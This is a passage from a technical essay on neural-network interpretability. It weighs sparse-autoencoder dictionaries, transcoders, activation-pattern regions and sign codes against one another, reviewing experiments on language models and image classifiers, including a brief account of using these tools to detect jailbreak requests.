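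For example, suppose a dictionary has three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same directions as its weights and has no biases. If only the first feature is present, at strength 2, then x = (2, 0). The encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, the ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, and the decoder rebuilds (2, 0) exactly. But if the first two features are both present at strength 1, the encoder gives each a strength of only 0.5, and the rebuilt vector is half as long as it should be. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions works well only when few features are present at once, so the method depends on sparsity.

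As a side effect, the penalty shrinks every strength, including correct ones. With one entry, a true strength of 2 and λ = 1, the SAE minimises (2 − z)² + z, which gives a strength of z = 1.5. The TopK variant avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty. It keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK makes the selection over a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more entries than others. Another variant, JumpReLU, gives entries a threshold below which they output zero.

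These dictionaries are large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 entries on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model whose internal state has 2,304 dimensions. They set the number of entries active at a time to between 80 and 320.

Black and colleagues objected that a direction describes the state of one layer and leaves out the computation that follows. Transcoders are the directions camp's closest answer. They have the same encoder and dictionary as an SAE, but they predict the next layer's activations instead of reconstructing those of the layer they read from. Each dictionary entry therefore links a condition in one layer to an effect in the next, as Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

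### The turn to dictionaries

In December 2022, about three months after the polytope proposal appeared, three of its eleven authors, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, reported promising results with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They made artificial activation vectors by adding up known features, about five at a time from a set of 512 in 256 dimensions, so that they could check which features the SAE found. The SAE received only the sums, and its dictionary came out close to the original features. This surprised them slightly, since the SAE might have found other directions that rebuilt the data just as well. They also tried the method on a small language model, but the results looked different enough from the artificial case that the researchers called for more experiments.

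Researchers could adopt directions and sparse dictionaries without giving up on regions. A group of regions marks where a computation applies, but clustering regions had not provided parts that researchers could add together, as a dictionary does.

In 2023, Cunningham, Sharkey and their colleagues applied SAEs to small transformers, as did a team led by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic. They found dictionary entries with clear meanings, such as DNA sequences and legal language. Researchers later trained larger SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and sparse dictionaries became a standard tool of the field. In a check that later became important, Bricken's team compared SAEs trained on a one-layer transformer with SAEs trained on a copy with random weights, and found that the entries from the trained model were clearly easier to interpret.

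### Readable entries from random networks

The same check gave a different result on larger models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of them. Some versions had entirely random weights, and another kept the learned word vectors and randomised the rest.

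They scored the dictionaries with a standard automated test. One language model reads texts on which a dictionary entry is active and writes an explanation of the entry. A language model is then given new texts with certain words marked, and uses the explanation to judge whether the marks are in the right places. In many settings, especially in the larger models, trained and random transformers had similar scores. Scores were close to chance only for a control in which each occurrence of a word received a new random vector.

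The control suggests that the readable entries may come from the structure of language itself. Each word appears in only a small share of texts, so language is already sparse before a network processes it. A random transformer may pass on much of this structure, and an SAE can then find it. Heap and colleagues consider this plausible but do not establish the mechanism.

Nanda's objection to regions therefore applies to dictionaries too. Random networks have regions, and SAEs trained on random networks have readable entries, so neither is enough to show that a researcher has found something the network learned. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between random and trained models that the standard scores did not detect. Entries in random models tended to respond to one word or a few, while entries in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, as one would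 expect if they stood for more abstract concepts.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

Korznikov and colleagues returned to artificial data, where the true features are known, and made the problem harder than in the 2022 experiment. They used 32 features per dimension instead of two, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 present at a time. They gave each SAE a dictionary of exactly the right size and set the number of active entries to the correct value.

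When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE types reproduced about two-thirds of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the features. The BatchTopK dictionary contained a close match for 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit on the number of active entries leaves less room for alternative solutions.

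Real features are probably not equally common, so they also tried a version in which some were thousands of times rarer than others. All four types then reproduced about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to use SAEs to find rare but dangerous behaviour, because the missing features would hardly affect the reconstruction score.

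Some theory explains why good solutions exist and training misses them. Tang and colleagues assume that features are nearly perpendicular directions. They prove that a dictionary with at least as many entries as features can then rebuild the activations almost perfectly, with each entry matching one feature. But they also prove that training can get stuck at other solutions. In their simplest case, there are two features and two entries, and only one entry may be active at a time. If the first entry responds more strongly to both features, the second never turns on, so training never improves it. The first settles on a weighted average of the two features, which makes it polysemantic, the same fault that SAEs were meant to fix in neurons.

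On real language models nobody has a list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with handicapped ones. In one version they fixed the dictionary directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another they fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each entry responds. In the mildest version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

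The mildest handicap made little difference. In one type of SAE, the share of variation it reproduced fell from 0.85 to 0.79. In another, the average interpretability score fell from 0.90 to 0.88. A test of causal editing found no loss. Researchers swap dictionary strengths between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo" to test whether the model will place Paris in Japan while keeping French as its language.

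Calling these SAEs "random" understates how much they could learn, though. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to the starting one. That leaves a lot of room for learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are nearly perpendicular. The SAEs with fully fixed directions are a stricter test, and they did worse on most measures. They reproduced only 0.58 of the variation, and they scored around 0.6 on editing, against roughly 0.73 for ordinary SAEs. They matched ordinary SAEs on one common test, which picks the single entry that best identifies a topic, profession or language, but with more than 70,000 entries to choose from, one is likely to do fairly well by luck.

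Korznikov and colleagues say explicitly that they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not judging the method itself. That seems right, given how well TopK did in the easier artificial case. They also list faults that other groups have found. Leask and colleagues concluded in 2025 that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning that no one dictionary is the correct list of a network's parts. Paulo and Belrose found, also in 2025, that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. A label from one dictionary may therefore have no counterpart in another, which limits how far researchers can reuse it.

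### Do dictionaries help with anything?

A dictionary could miss the true features and still be useful. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this by trying to detect users who want help with something harmful. They trained detectors on some kinds of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and tested them on other kinds. They compared detectors that used a few SAE entries with linear probes, which learn a single direction in the model's activations from labelled examples.

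The team expected a detector built from a few meaningful entries to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because it would be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data. It did worse than the linear probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, likewise found that simple methods could match SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had looked promising, including finding misleading correlations and spotting poor-quality datasets. Other groups had reported disappointing results from using SAEs to steer models and to remove knowledge from them. Given these results, Smith and colleagues decided to make basic research on SAEs a lower priority for the time being.

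These results count against dictionaries much more than against directions. A linear probe is a direction, and this one worked surprisingly well on a complicated concept. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the SAE had missed a direction that was there or had correctly left it out because harmful intent is a mixture of many simpler concepts. In the second case, the direction would be useful but would not be a basic unit of the network, however accurate the probe was.

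Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better detectors than a linear probe. Marks said the experiment tested whether detectors generalise better when they rely on only a few concepts, which could be false however good the dictionary was. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggested the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. The team had changed its mind more because of the accumulated faults and the shortage of convincing successes than because of any one experiment.

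Another defence is that researchers have been testing SAEs on the wrong kind of task. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) accepts that SAEs may be worse than simpler methods when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. But a linear probe needs labelled examples of that concept, while an SAE can find concepts that nobody thought to label. The paper suggests using SAEs to look for unsuspected biases in a model or unknown predictors of health outcomes. The DeepMind team had a small success of this kind when its SAE detectors revealed misleading correlations in the training data, although Kantamneni and colleagues' results suggest that simpler methods might have found them too.

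Marks sees most of the value of SAEs in cases where researchers know what they want to remove from a model's reasoning but have no data that isolates it. Marks and colleagues had used SAE entries to stop a profession classifier from relying on gender, without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than it looked, and became less confident that the method would work on harder ones. Marks still thinks that few other techniques could even attempt them.

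Marks is also content to treat SAEs as a sophisticated form of clustering that is loosely connected to the model's mechanisms. Marks accepts that people who had counted on SAEs for a complete and accurate list of a network's features have good reason to be disappointed.

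## The case that the on/off pattern carries most of the information

*The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that nearly all the information a trained image classifier uses, if the network is wide and deep, lies in which neurons are on rather than in how strongly they fire. If this is right, it helps the case for labeling regions rather than dictionaries, since the on/off pattern identifies a region. But a pattern could contain the information needed to predict an image's class without being a good unit of meaning.

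### Sign and magnitude

Göring and colleagues write each neuron's output h as a product:

h = S × M

S is the sign of h, +1 or −1, and M is its magnitude. A ReLU neuron that is off outputs zero, and its sign is −1 by convention. In a ReLU network the list of signs, or sign code, is therefore the activation pattern with −1 in place of 0. In the three-neuron network from earlier sections, the input (0.2, 0.3) produces outputs 0.2, 0.3 and 0, so the signs are +1, +1 and −1, and the magnitudes equal the outputs.

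The same split works for SiLU and GELU, two smooth functions that many newer networks use instead of ReLU, and for the older tanh. All three give outputs the same sign as the pre-activation. For example, SiLU turns 1 into 0.73 and −1 into −0.27. Networks built from these functions have no exactly affine regions, but the sign of each output still shows which side of the neuron's boundary the input is on.

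In a ReLU network, the list of activation magnitudes already contains the on/off pattern, because a magnitude of zero means that the neuron is off. The magnitudes therefore carry at least as much information as the pattern. The claim that the pattern carries most of the information has to mean that a classifier makes little use of how strongly the active neurons fire.

### Reading the class from the pattern

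He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, had already found that simple methods can read an image's class from its activation pattern. They measured two things. The first, the redundancy ratio, is (n − m)/n, where n is the number of images and m is the number of regions that contain them. The ratio is 0.4 if 100 images fall into 60 regions, and 0 if every image has its own region. The second is how accurately a simple method can classify images from their patterns alone. One such method, k-nearest neighbours, gives each image the most common label among the training images with the most similar patterns. Another, K-means, sorts the patterns into clusters without using labels, then gives each cluster a single label.

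In five convolutional networks trained on MNIST handwritten digits, the redundancy ratio was almost zero and k-nearest neighbours was 98.6% to 99.5% accurate. K-means scored at least 98.3% on four of the networks but only 69.9% on the fifth.

A low redundancy ratio shows little by itself, because an untrained network also gave almost every digit its own region. But the untrained network's patterns predicted the class poorly, so training must have brought the patterns of same-class images closer together. In MNIST networks with one hidden layer, the accuracy of predicting the class from the patterns also rose with width, from about 25% in the narrowest network to over 90% for k-nearest neighbours in the widest, which had 100 neurons. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, predictions from the patterns of plain five-layer networks were only about 50% accurate, but the networks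 themselves did no better.

He and colleagues also looked at layers separately. The first layer's pattern was nearly unique to each image but was little help in identifying its class. In later layers, more images shared a pattern and the class became easier to identify from it. The last layer's pattern was about as useful as that of the whole network.

They also found that points drawn at random shared regions much more than real digits did, with a redundancy ratio above 0.8. They explain this by suggesting that training divides the space finely only around real data. But they drew the random points from a ball of radius 1, while a typical MNIST image lies about 9 units from the origin. The points may instead have shared regions because they were close together.

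Göring and colleagues ran a larger version of the nearest-neighbour test, using only the signs of the last hidden layer. They trained 540 models, covering three architectures (plain feedforward networks, ResNets and vision transformers), four activation functions, three image datasets, five training-set sizes and three random seeds. For each test image, they found the 15 training images whose sign patterns were closest in Hamming distance and took a majority vote of their labels. This classifier had no access to magnitudes or to the network's weights, yet its accuracy was close to the full network's throughout.

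The 540 models were all fairly wide and deep. When Göring and colleagues varied width and depth on CIFAR-10, they found large gaps in accuracy for narrow or shallow networks and gaps below three percentage points for networks that were wide and deep enough. But widening a network does not always close the gap. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, a network with eight layers of 256 neurons had a gap of less than one point, while a network with eight layers of 1,024 neurons was 82.6% accurate and its signs gave 78.0%. With ten layers of 1,024 neurons, the figures were 83.0% and 82.6%.

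The signs could identify an image's class even though the networks had not undergone neural collapse. In neural collapse, long training bunches the activations of each class tightly around their average, so any summary of the activations would reveal the class. Göring and colleagues tested for this by assigning each image to the class with the nearest average activation. This gave at most about 70% accuracy on SVHN, in networks that were themselves about 80% accurate.

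The match in accuracy doesn't show that the network classifies by its signs, however, because two classifiers with equal error rates can still make different errors. It also doesn't show that magnitudes would do worse. In *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, Davel, Theunissen and colleagues (2020) divided the computation of ReLU networks into a discrete part, the on/off states, and a continuous part, the pre-activation values, and could build a classifier from either one. Both parts may well contain the class label.

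### Training new weights behind fixed gates

A ReLU neuron acts as a gate that is open when the neuron is on and closed when it is off. In *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020) tested how much of what a network learns lies in these gates. They used two networks of the same shape, one of which supplied the gates for both. The second network had its own weights, but each of its neurons was open or closed according to the matching neuron in the first.

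In one experiment, a gate network was trained in the usual way and frozen, and a second network that used its gates was then trained from random weights. The second network reached 79.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 80.3% for an ordinary network. With gates from an untrained network, accuracy was only 67.1%. Accuracy rose steadily from 72% to 79.4% as the gates were copied from later stages of the gate network's training.

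Lakshminarayanan and Singh concluded that almost all the useful information is stored in the gates. Their results also support a weaker claim. Guessing among ten classes is 10% accurate, so trained weights behind random gates gained 57 of the roughly 70 percentage points above chance, and learned gates added the other 13. Fiat and colleagues had earlier proposed nearly the opposite, that ReLU networks succeed mainly because of their trained weights. Frozen gates also did less well in a second convolutional network, with 63.1% accuracy against 67.0% under one training method.

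In this experiment the image entered both networks, so the second one could use more than the gates. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021), in *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality*, instead gave the second network a constant input of 1 for every image, so the image could affect the output only through the gates. Accuracy hardly changed. It also hardly changed when they shuffled the order in which the second network's layers received their gates, which is surprising if one thinks of each layer as building on the features of the layer before.

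But the gates in the 2021 experiment were not strictly on or off. So that the gates could be trained along with the weights, each took a value between 0 and 1:

gate = 1/(1 + e^(−10z))

A pre-activation of 1 gives a gate of almost exactly 1, but a pre-activation of 0.1 gives 0.73, so gates near the thresholds could carry some information about magnitude. The 2020 experiment with frozen gates used strict on/off gates, but its second network received the image as input. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that gates carry a great deal of information, although neither completely isolates the on/off pattern.

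Lakshminarayanan and Singh also computed the gates with a purely linear network. Every gate then switches along a flat boundary in the space of images, whereas the boundaries of deeper neurons normally bend. Networks with these gates still reached at least 83.8% of the accuracy of standard ones on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100.

### Flipping signs and scrambling magnitudes

Göring and colleagues altered the outputs of neurons in trained networks in two tests. In the first, they picked neurons at random in every hidden layer and reversed the signs of their outputs, keeping the magnitudes. In the second, they kept the signs of the chosen neurons' outputs and replaced the magnitudes with random numbers. They ran both tests on plain feedforward networks trained on SVHN and on ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, with four activation functions each.

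Flipping 20% of the signs reduced accuracy to chance (about 10%) in all eight cases. Replacing every magnitude in every layer lowered accuracy far less. The ResNets stayed at 93–95%, while the plain networks lost about 36 percentage points with ReLU, 34 with GELU, 32 with SiLU and only 2 with tanh.

Göring and colleagues explain this ranking by how differently each function handles positive and negative inputs. With tanh, changing the sign of the input changes only the sign of the output. A function's departure from this symmetry can be measured by averaging its outputs at 1 and −1, which gives 0 for tanh, 0.23 for SiLU, 0.34 for GELU and 0.50 for ReLU. The order matches that of the losses, but the sizes don't, since SiLU is less than half as asymmetric as ReLU on this measure and lost almost as much. ReLU's loss may also be partly due to the procedure. An off neuron has sign −1, so giving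 it a random magnitude, as the definition prescribes, would make its output negative, which a ReLU neuron's output never is.

The two tests treat errors very differently, so the contrast between signs and magnitudes may be less overwhelming than it looks. A flipped sign can change more signs and magnitudes in the next layer, and so on through the network. In the magnitude test, Göring and colleagues recorded the signs from a normal run and enforced them at every layer, so errors in the magnitudes could not change any signs.

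Enforcing the recorded signs puts information back into the network. For example, the fourth neuron added to the small network earlier turns on when y is above 0.25. The inputs (0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3) have the same first-layer pattern, 110, but y is 0.2 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so only the second turns the neuron on. The first-layer magnitudes therefore decide whether it turns on. If an experimenter scrambled those magnitudes and then set the fourth neuron to its recorded state, its sign would still carry information from the original magnitudes.

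When the noise is at full strength, what the earlier layers of a plain network compute during the test has no effect on the result, because the output layer receives only the recorded signs of the last hidden layer multiplied by random numbers. The test therefore measures how well the output layer performs when the layer below it has the correct signs. ResNets perform very well. Göring and colleagues credit the skip connections, but a ResNet also averages each feature over positions in the image just before the output layer, which would smooth out much of the noise.

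The percentages are also hard to compare. Suppose a layer's outputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero. Replacing all the magnitudes with this kind of noise leaves the activation vector with a cosine similarity of 2/π, or about 0.64, to the original. Flipping a share α of the signs leaves a similarity of 1 − 2α, which is also 0.64 when α is 18%. This is only a rough guide for ReLU outputs, which are not symmetric, but in a layer like the one described, flipping 20% of the signs is about as large a change as replacing all the magnitudes. So much of the difference in damage could come from letting one kind of error, but not the other, build up from layer to layer.

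Göring and colleagues say that the asymmetry is deliberate. They wanted to know whether magnitudes matter once the signs are fixed, and they enforced the signs because the scrambled magnitudes would otherwise have flipped signs in later layers. This means that networks need reasonably accurate magnitudes to compute the right signs, so the experiment does not show that a network could run on signs alone.

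### Pushing same-class patterns apart

A network could give each training image its own arbitrary pattern and learn a label for each, but this wouldn't help it classify new images. Göring and colleagues therefore asked whether good performance on new images depends on same-class images having similar patterns. They measured this similarity with purity, the share of an image's five nearest neighbours in pattern that belong to its class. Across plain networks of many sizes, purity on the training images rose with test accuracy (rank correlation 0.83).

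To test whether the link was causal, they added a penalty during training for pairs of same-class images with overlapping patterns:

penalty = average of (gᵢ · gⱼ)² over same-class pairs

Here gᵢ is a smoothed version of image i's on/off pattern across all hidden layers, rescaled to length 1. The product gᵢ · gⱼ is large when many of the same neurons are on for both images and zero when none are. A SiLU network with eight layers of 1,024 neurons still reached 97% training accuracy with the penalty, but its test accuracy fell to about 40%, roughly half that of a normally trained network, and its purity fell to 0.34. ReLU and GELU networks also kept training accuracies of at least 97% and did much worse on test images. Tanh networks, for which the penalty used signs instead of on/off states, were less affected.

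This is good evidence that shared patterns matter for generalisation, at least in these networks, but it doesn't separate signs from magnitudes. If two images have no active ReLU neurons in common, their activation vectors are perpendicular, so the penalty removes the similarity in magnitudes too. The penalty also comes close to forcing the network to memorise. A training image changes only the incoming weights of neurons that are active for it, so the network can learn little about one image from another that shares no active neurons with it. Göring and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may affect other properties that go along with similar patterns.

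### Why width might favour signs

Göring and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why signs might dominate in wide networks. With d neurons in the last hidden layer, the score for class c is:

f_c = w_c1 S₁M₁ + w_c2 S₂M₂ + … + w_cd S_d M_d + b_c

Replacing each magnitude with the neuron's average for that sign gives a new score that depends on the image only through the signs. For a ReLU neuron, the replacement value is zero when the neuron is off and its average output when it is on. The error is the sum of the neurons' deviations from these averages.

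Now compare the winning class with a rival. Each neuron's sign adds to or subtracts from the winner's lead, rather like a vote. If the votes favour the winner by m on average, the lead from signs is dm. The deviations are positive for some neurons and negative for others, so if they are mostly unrelated they partly cancel, and their total is typically about σ√d, where σ is the typical size of one neuron's deviation. The ratio of the two is:

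dm / (σ√d) = (m/σ)√d

With m = 0.1 and σ = 1, a layer of 100 neurons has a lead of 10 and noise of 10, so the magnitudes could easily change the answer. With 10,000 neurons, the lead is 1,000 and the noise is only 100.

Their theorem turns this ratio into a bound. Let Z be the lead from signs divided by the typical size of the deviations, taken for whichever rival makes it smallest. The sign-only version can disagree with the full network only if the deviations outweigh the lead from signs. For each rival this has a probability of at most 1/Z², so with C classes:

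share of disagreements ≤ (C − 1) × average of 1/Z²

For ten classes, a Z of 10 on every image would guarantee at least 91% agreement, but a Z of 3 would give no guarantee because the bound on disagreement would be 100%.

In practice, Z grows much more slowly with width than expected from the simple argument. If m and σ stayed the same, a 64-fold increase in width would multiply Z by eight. In six-layer SiLU networks on CIFAR-10, Z rose only from about 4 at width 64 to about 9 at width 4,096, so m and σ evidently change with width. The assumption that neurons' deviations are unrelated also becomes less accurate. In networks trained on SVHN, the average correlation between deviations was at most 0.10 up to width 256 but could reach about 0.6 at widths of 512 and above.

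Depth matters at least as much. With one hidden layer, Z stayed below 0.23 even at width 4,096, because the votes hardly favoured any class. On SVHN, the sign-only version agreed with the full network on fewer than 35% of images with one layer, but on more than 90% with six layers of at least 64 neurons each.

The theorem is least useful for tanh networks, where Z was only about 0.5, and for ResNets, yet the performance of these networks barely dropped when the scrambling test randomized their magnitudes. Plain SiLU networks, for which the theorem works best, lost 32 points. One explanation is that the theorem's sign-only version keeps each neuron's average magnitudes, while the scrambling test discards them. In plain SiLU networks, a neuron's typical strength seems to matter a good deal, even if its variation from image to image matters much less.

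### A class label and a unit of meaning

All of this evidence comes from small image classifiers. Göring and colleagues leave language models and regression, where the output is a number, to future work. Regression is an obvious problem for the claim, because inputs with the same pattern can have different outputs. In *Bag of Dims*, Nalagatla makes a related claim about signs in the internal states of language models.

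Even for classification, the label is only a small part of what a pattern can encode. Specifying one of ten classes takes about 3.3 bits, and the pattern of a layer with 1,024 neurons has 1,024 bits. Researchers who test whether they can read the class from the pattern learn almost nothing about what the rest of it means, or whether it breaks into parts they could label and reuse.

Directions pass the same test by construction. A classifier computes each class score by projecting the last hidden layer onto a direction given by the output weights, so ten directions carry all the information the network uses to choose among ten classes. Göring and colleagues suggest that the sign code may be the "natural unit of analysis" for these networks, but they contrast it with the network's continuous weights and do not compare it with directions as a way of explaining what a network has learned. One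 of their main hopes is a better theory of generalisation.

The layers whose patterns best predict the class may also be the least informative about how the network reached its answer. Davel and colleagues measured how many different patterns a layer effectively used for the roughly 1,000 test images of one class. In the first two layers, almost every image had its own pattern, but in the later layers of large enough networks, the effective number was close to one. If every image of a seven has the same pattern, that pattern can identify the digit but not the strokes that led to the answer, so a researcher would have to look for those in earlier layers.

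## Whether inputs with similar patterns share a meaning

If groups of regions are units of meaning, the inputs in each group should share something a person can name. Researchers have mostly tested this by grouping inputs with similar activation patterns, then looking at which inputs fall in the same group.

### Ten clumps of digits

Srivastava, Masci and colleagues studied this question in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (2014), eight years before the polytope proposal. They viewed a ReLU network as a large collection of linear networks with shared weights, and expected similar inputs to activate similar subsets of neurons.

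Srivastava and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST handwritten digits and recorded which of the 1,000 neurons in the last hidden layer were on for each of the 10,000 test images. They then plotted these patterns in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method designed to keep close neighbours close together. The plot had ten clear clusters, one for each digit. Some 4s lay among the 9s, which the researchers took to mean that the wrong subset of neurons had turned on.

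They checked the map with a nearest-neighbour vote like those in the previous section, but did not run a clustering algorithm. The vote made 158 errors on the test images, against 161 for the network. They also tracked the patterns during training. In the first few passes through the data, the average neuron changed state for up to 20% of the images from one pass to the next. This share soon fell below 5%, so the assignment of neurons to images settled early, and later training mostly adjusted the weights.

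In an untrained network, the map of the last hidden layer showed no structure, but the map of the first hidden layer showed some. Random neurons close to the input can therefore keep similar images together.

These results are good evidence that a trained classifier's patterns follow its classes. It would be more informative to find groups matching concepts that were not labeled in the training data.

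### Clusters in InceptionV1 and GPT-2

Black and colleagues looked for such groups in the image classifier InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2 small. They used HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense clumps of points and does not need to know in advance how many there are. It works in four steps:

1. Measure how crowded the area around each point is, using the distance to one of its nearest neighbours, and treat points in sparse areas as further apart than they are.
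2. Link all points that are within some cutoff distance of each other, then gradually lower the cutoff so that large linked groups break into smaller ones.
3. Ignore any piece that has fewer points than a chosen minimum.
4. Keep the clusters that survive over a wide range of cutoffs, and label every other point as noise.

For example, take seven patterns of eight digits, with Hamming distance as the measure and a minimum cluster size of three:

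11110000, 11110001, 11100000
00001111, 00001110, 00011111
10101010

At a cutoff of 3, all seven form one group, because 10101010 is at distance 3 from both 11100000 and 00001110 and so connects the two rows above it. At a cutoff of 2, each of those rows forms its own cluster of three, and 10101010 becomes noise.

Black and colleagues first clustered raw activations from InceptionV1. For each image, they formed a vector from the values of all the channels in one branch of a middle layer at a single position. (A channel is a detector that the network applies at every position in the image.) They displayed a random selection of the clusters that contained enough images, and found clusters for specific kinds of animal.

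GPT-2 small reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Black and colleagues took six evenly spaced tokens from each sequence of 1,024, skipping the first 100, and clustered the activations of all 3,072 neurons in a layer. One cluster in the first layer contained the word "is" and its contraction. Clusters in a middle layer contained dates and the slashes in file paths, and later layers had clusters for DNA sequences and particular emotional states. Black and colleagues judged that most clusters in both networks had one meaning.

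They then replaced each neuron's pre-activation in GPT-2 with a 1 or a 0 and clustered the patterns by Hamming distance. Some patterns covered several layers, such as the last three, which give a pattern of 9,216 digits. These clusters were readable too. An early layer grouped "http" with "https", and a later one grouped different terms for the patients in medical trials. Patterns over several late layers produced clusters for decimal points, for references to figures and tables, and for spans of time such as "three years" and "months ago".

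The decimal-point cluster is one of the more impressive, because its examples come from arithmetic exercises, tables of crystal structure and a chemistry procedure. Other labels are less certain. Black and colleagues describe one pattern cluster as words followed by commas, then suggest "conjunctive pronouns" with a question mark. They label a cluster of raw activations "multiples of ten", but every example they show comes from an exercise in rounding numbers, so "rounding exercises" would fit just as well. In the "is" cluster, three of the five examples come from the same passage of dialogue. Some clusters may therefore reflect a repeated type of text more than a concept.

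### Why binarising loses so little

Black and colleagues found it mildly surprising that clustering still worked after they discarded the magnitudes. Their explanation is that each digit shows which side of a boundary the input is on, and thousands of digits together narrow its position to a small region. In the three-neuron network from earlier sections, the pattern 110 contains no magnitudes, yet it shows that both inputs are between 0 and 1.

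The Hamming distance between two long patterns can accurately measure the angle between the vectors that produced them, even if the neurons have learned nothing. Suppose that every boundary passes through the origin at a random angle. The chance that a boundary separates two vectors is then the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. If the vectors are 30 degrees apart, their patterns should differ in about a sixth of their digits, or 512 out of 3,072. Chance variation is typically about 21 digits, which corresponds to an error of only 1.2 degrees.

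The calculation suggests that clusters of patterns may be much the same as clusters of directions, although real boundaries are not random and most do not pass through the origin. In the idealised case, a pattern loses only a vector's overall length, which LayerNorm mostly removes in GPT-2. The success of pattern clustering is therefore little evidence that regions are better units than directions.

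Binarising has a larger cost on harder tasks. Srivastava and colleagues tested it on photographs with maxout networks, in which linear units compete in small groups and each group outputs its largest value. The pattern records which unit won in each group. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, nearest-neighbour classification from the last hidden layer had the following error rates:

| What the classifier compared | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
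|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the groups | 9.6% | 37.5% |
| Values of the individual units | 10.1% | 41.4% |
| Patterns only | 11.4% | 43.6% |

Discarding the individual units' values raised the error by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 points on CIFAR-100. The gap between patterns and the groups' outputs was wider, at 6.1 points on CIFAR-100. With a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a vote based on patterns left the right class out of its top five answers 20.4% of the time, against 13.5% for the network itself. This comparison changes both the classification method and the information available, so it doesn't isolate the effect of binarising.

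### Sixty-four directions

Black and colleagues also compared their pattern clusters with directions in layer 4 of GPT-2 small. They found 64 directions using non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few shared directions, with no negative weights. Separately, they clustered the binary patterns from the same layer and labelled the clusters by reading the text in them.

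For each direction, Black and colleagues measured its cosine similarity with every activation vector and plotted the results, coloured by cluster. A direction with several unrelated meanings should have several clusters among the vectors most closely aligned with it. The directions were largely monosemantic, and they also found monosemantic directions in InceptionV1 using the same procedure. They concluded that some directions keep their meaning across all regions of a layer.

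This supports the rival view. A direction that has the same meaning everywhere is simpler than a collection of regions, and here a basic method found such directions without any information about regions. Individual neurons still looked highly polysemantic, as defenders of directions would expect.

However, the test favored directions in one respect. Black and colleagues showed only the vectors with the highest similarities and ignored the smallest clusters, so a direction could have had other meanings at lower similarities. They cite Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found in 2021 that the strongest examples for a neuron in the language model BERT could suggest one simple concept when the neuron encoded something much more complicated.

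The comparison also did not directly test Black and colleagues' first prediction, about polysemantic directions. One could test this by checking whether the activations of the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to dog noses and metal poles split into a group for each. A reader of the proposal pointed out that such a split would be surprising and strong evidence, whereas one would expect similar inputs to have similar full activation vectors anyway. The clustering experiments mainly show this expected similarity.

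*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) comes closer to this test. It splits the activations of 50 randomly chosen neurons in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google language model, into clusters, and uses another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to tell the clusters apart. Claude did about equally well with every clustering method when it was given the activations themselves. In a harder version, it was given information only about the four other neurons most closely associated with each cluster. Its accuracy was then highest for two simple baselines, one of which applied K-means to the raw activations, and lower for clusters built from transcoder features.

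This result gives some support to the idea that one neuron's activity divides into distinguishable groups, and it suggests that a learned dictionary isn't always the best way to find them. But the clusters depended on how strongly neurons fired, not just on which were on. Two clusters can also be easy to tell apart without each having a single meaning, as when one contains dogs and boats and the other contains cats and clocks.

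### What readable clusters leave open

Black and colleagues expected their clusters to be interpretable because networks compute fairly smooth functions, so any small enough neighbourhood of activation space should contain inputs that the network treats alike. They said the choice of clustering algorithm was unimportant, since any method that grouped sufficiently close activations or patterns should produce clusters with one meaning.

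If inputs with similar patterns also have almost identical activation vectors, clusters with a clear meaning are weak evidence for regions over directions. Someone who thinks features are directions would also expect those inputs to share a meaning, because their activations contain nearly the same features in nearly the same amounts. The evidence would favour regions only if pattern clusters were more consistent in meaning than equally small clusters of raw activations, or divided inputs in better places. Black and colleagues did not make this comparison.

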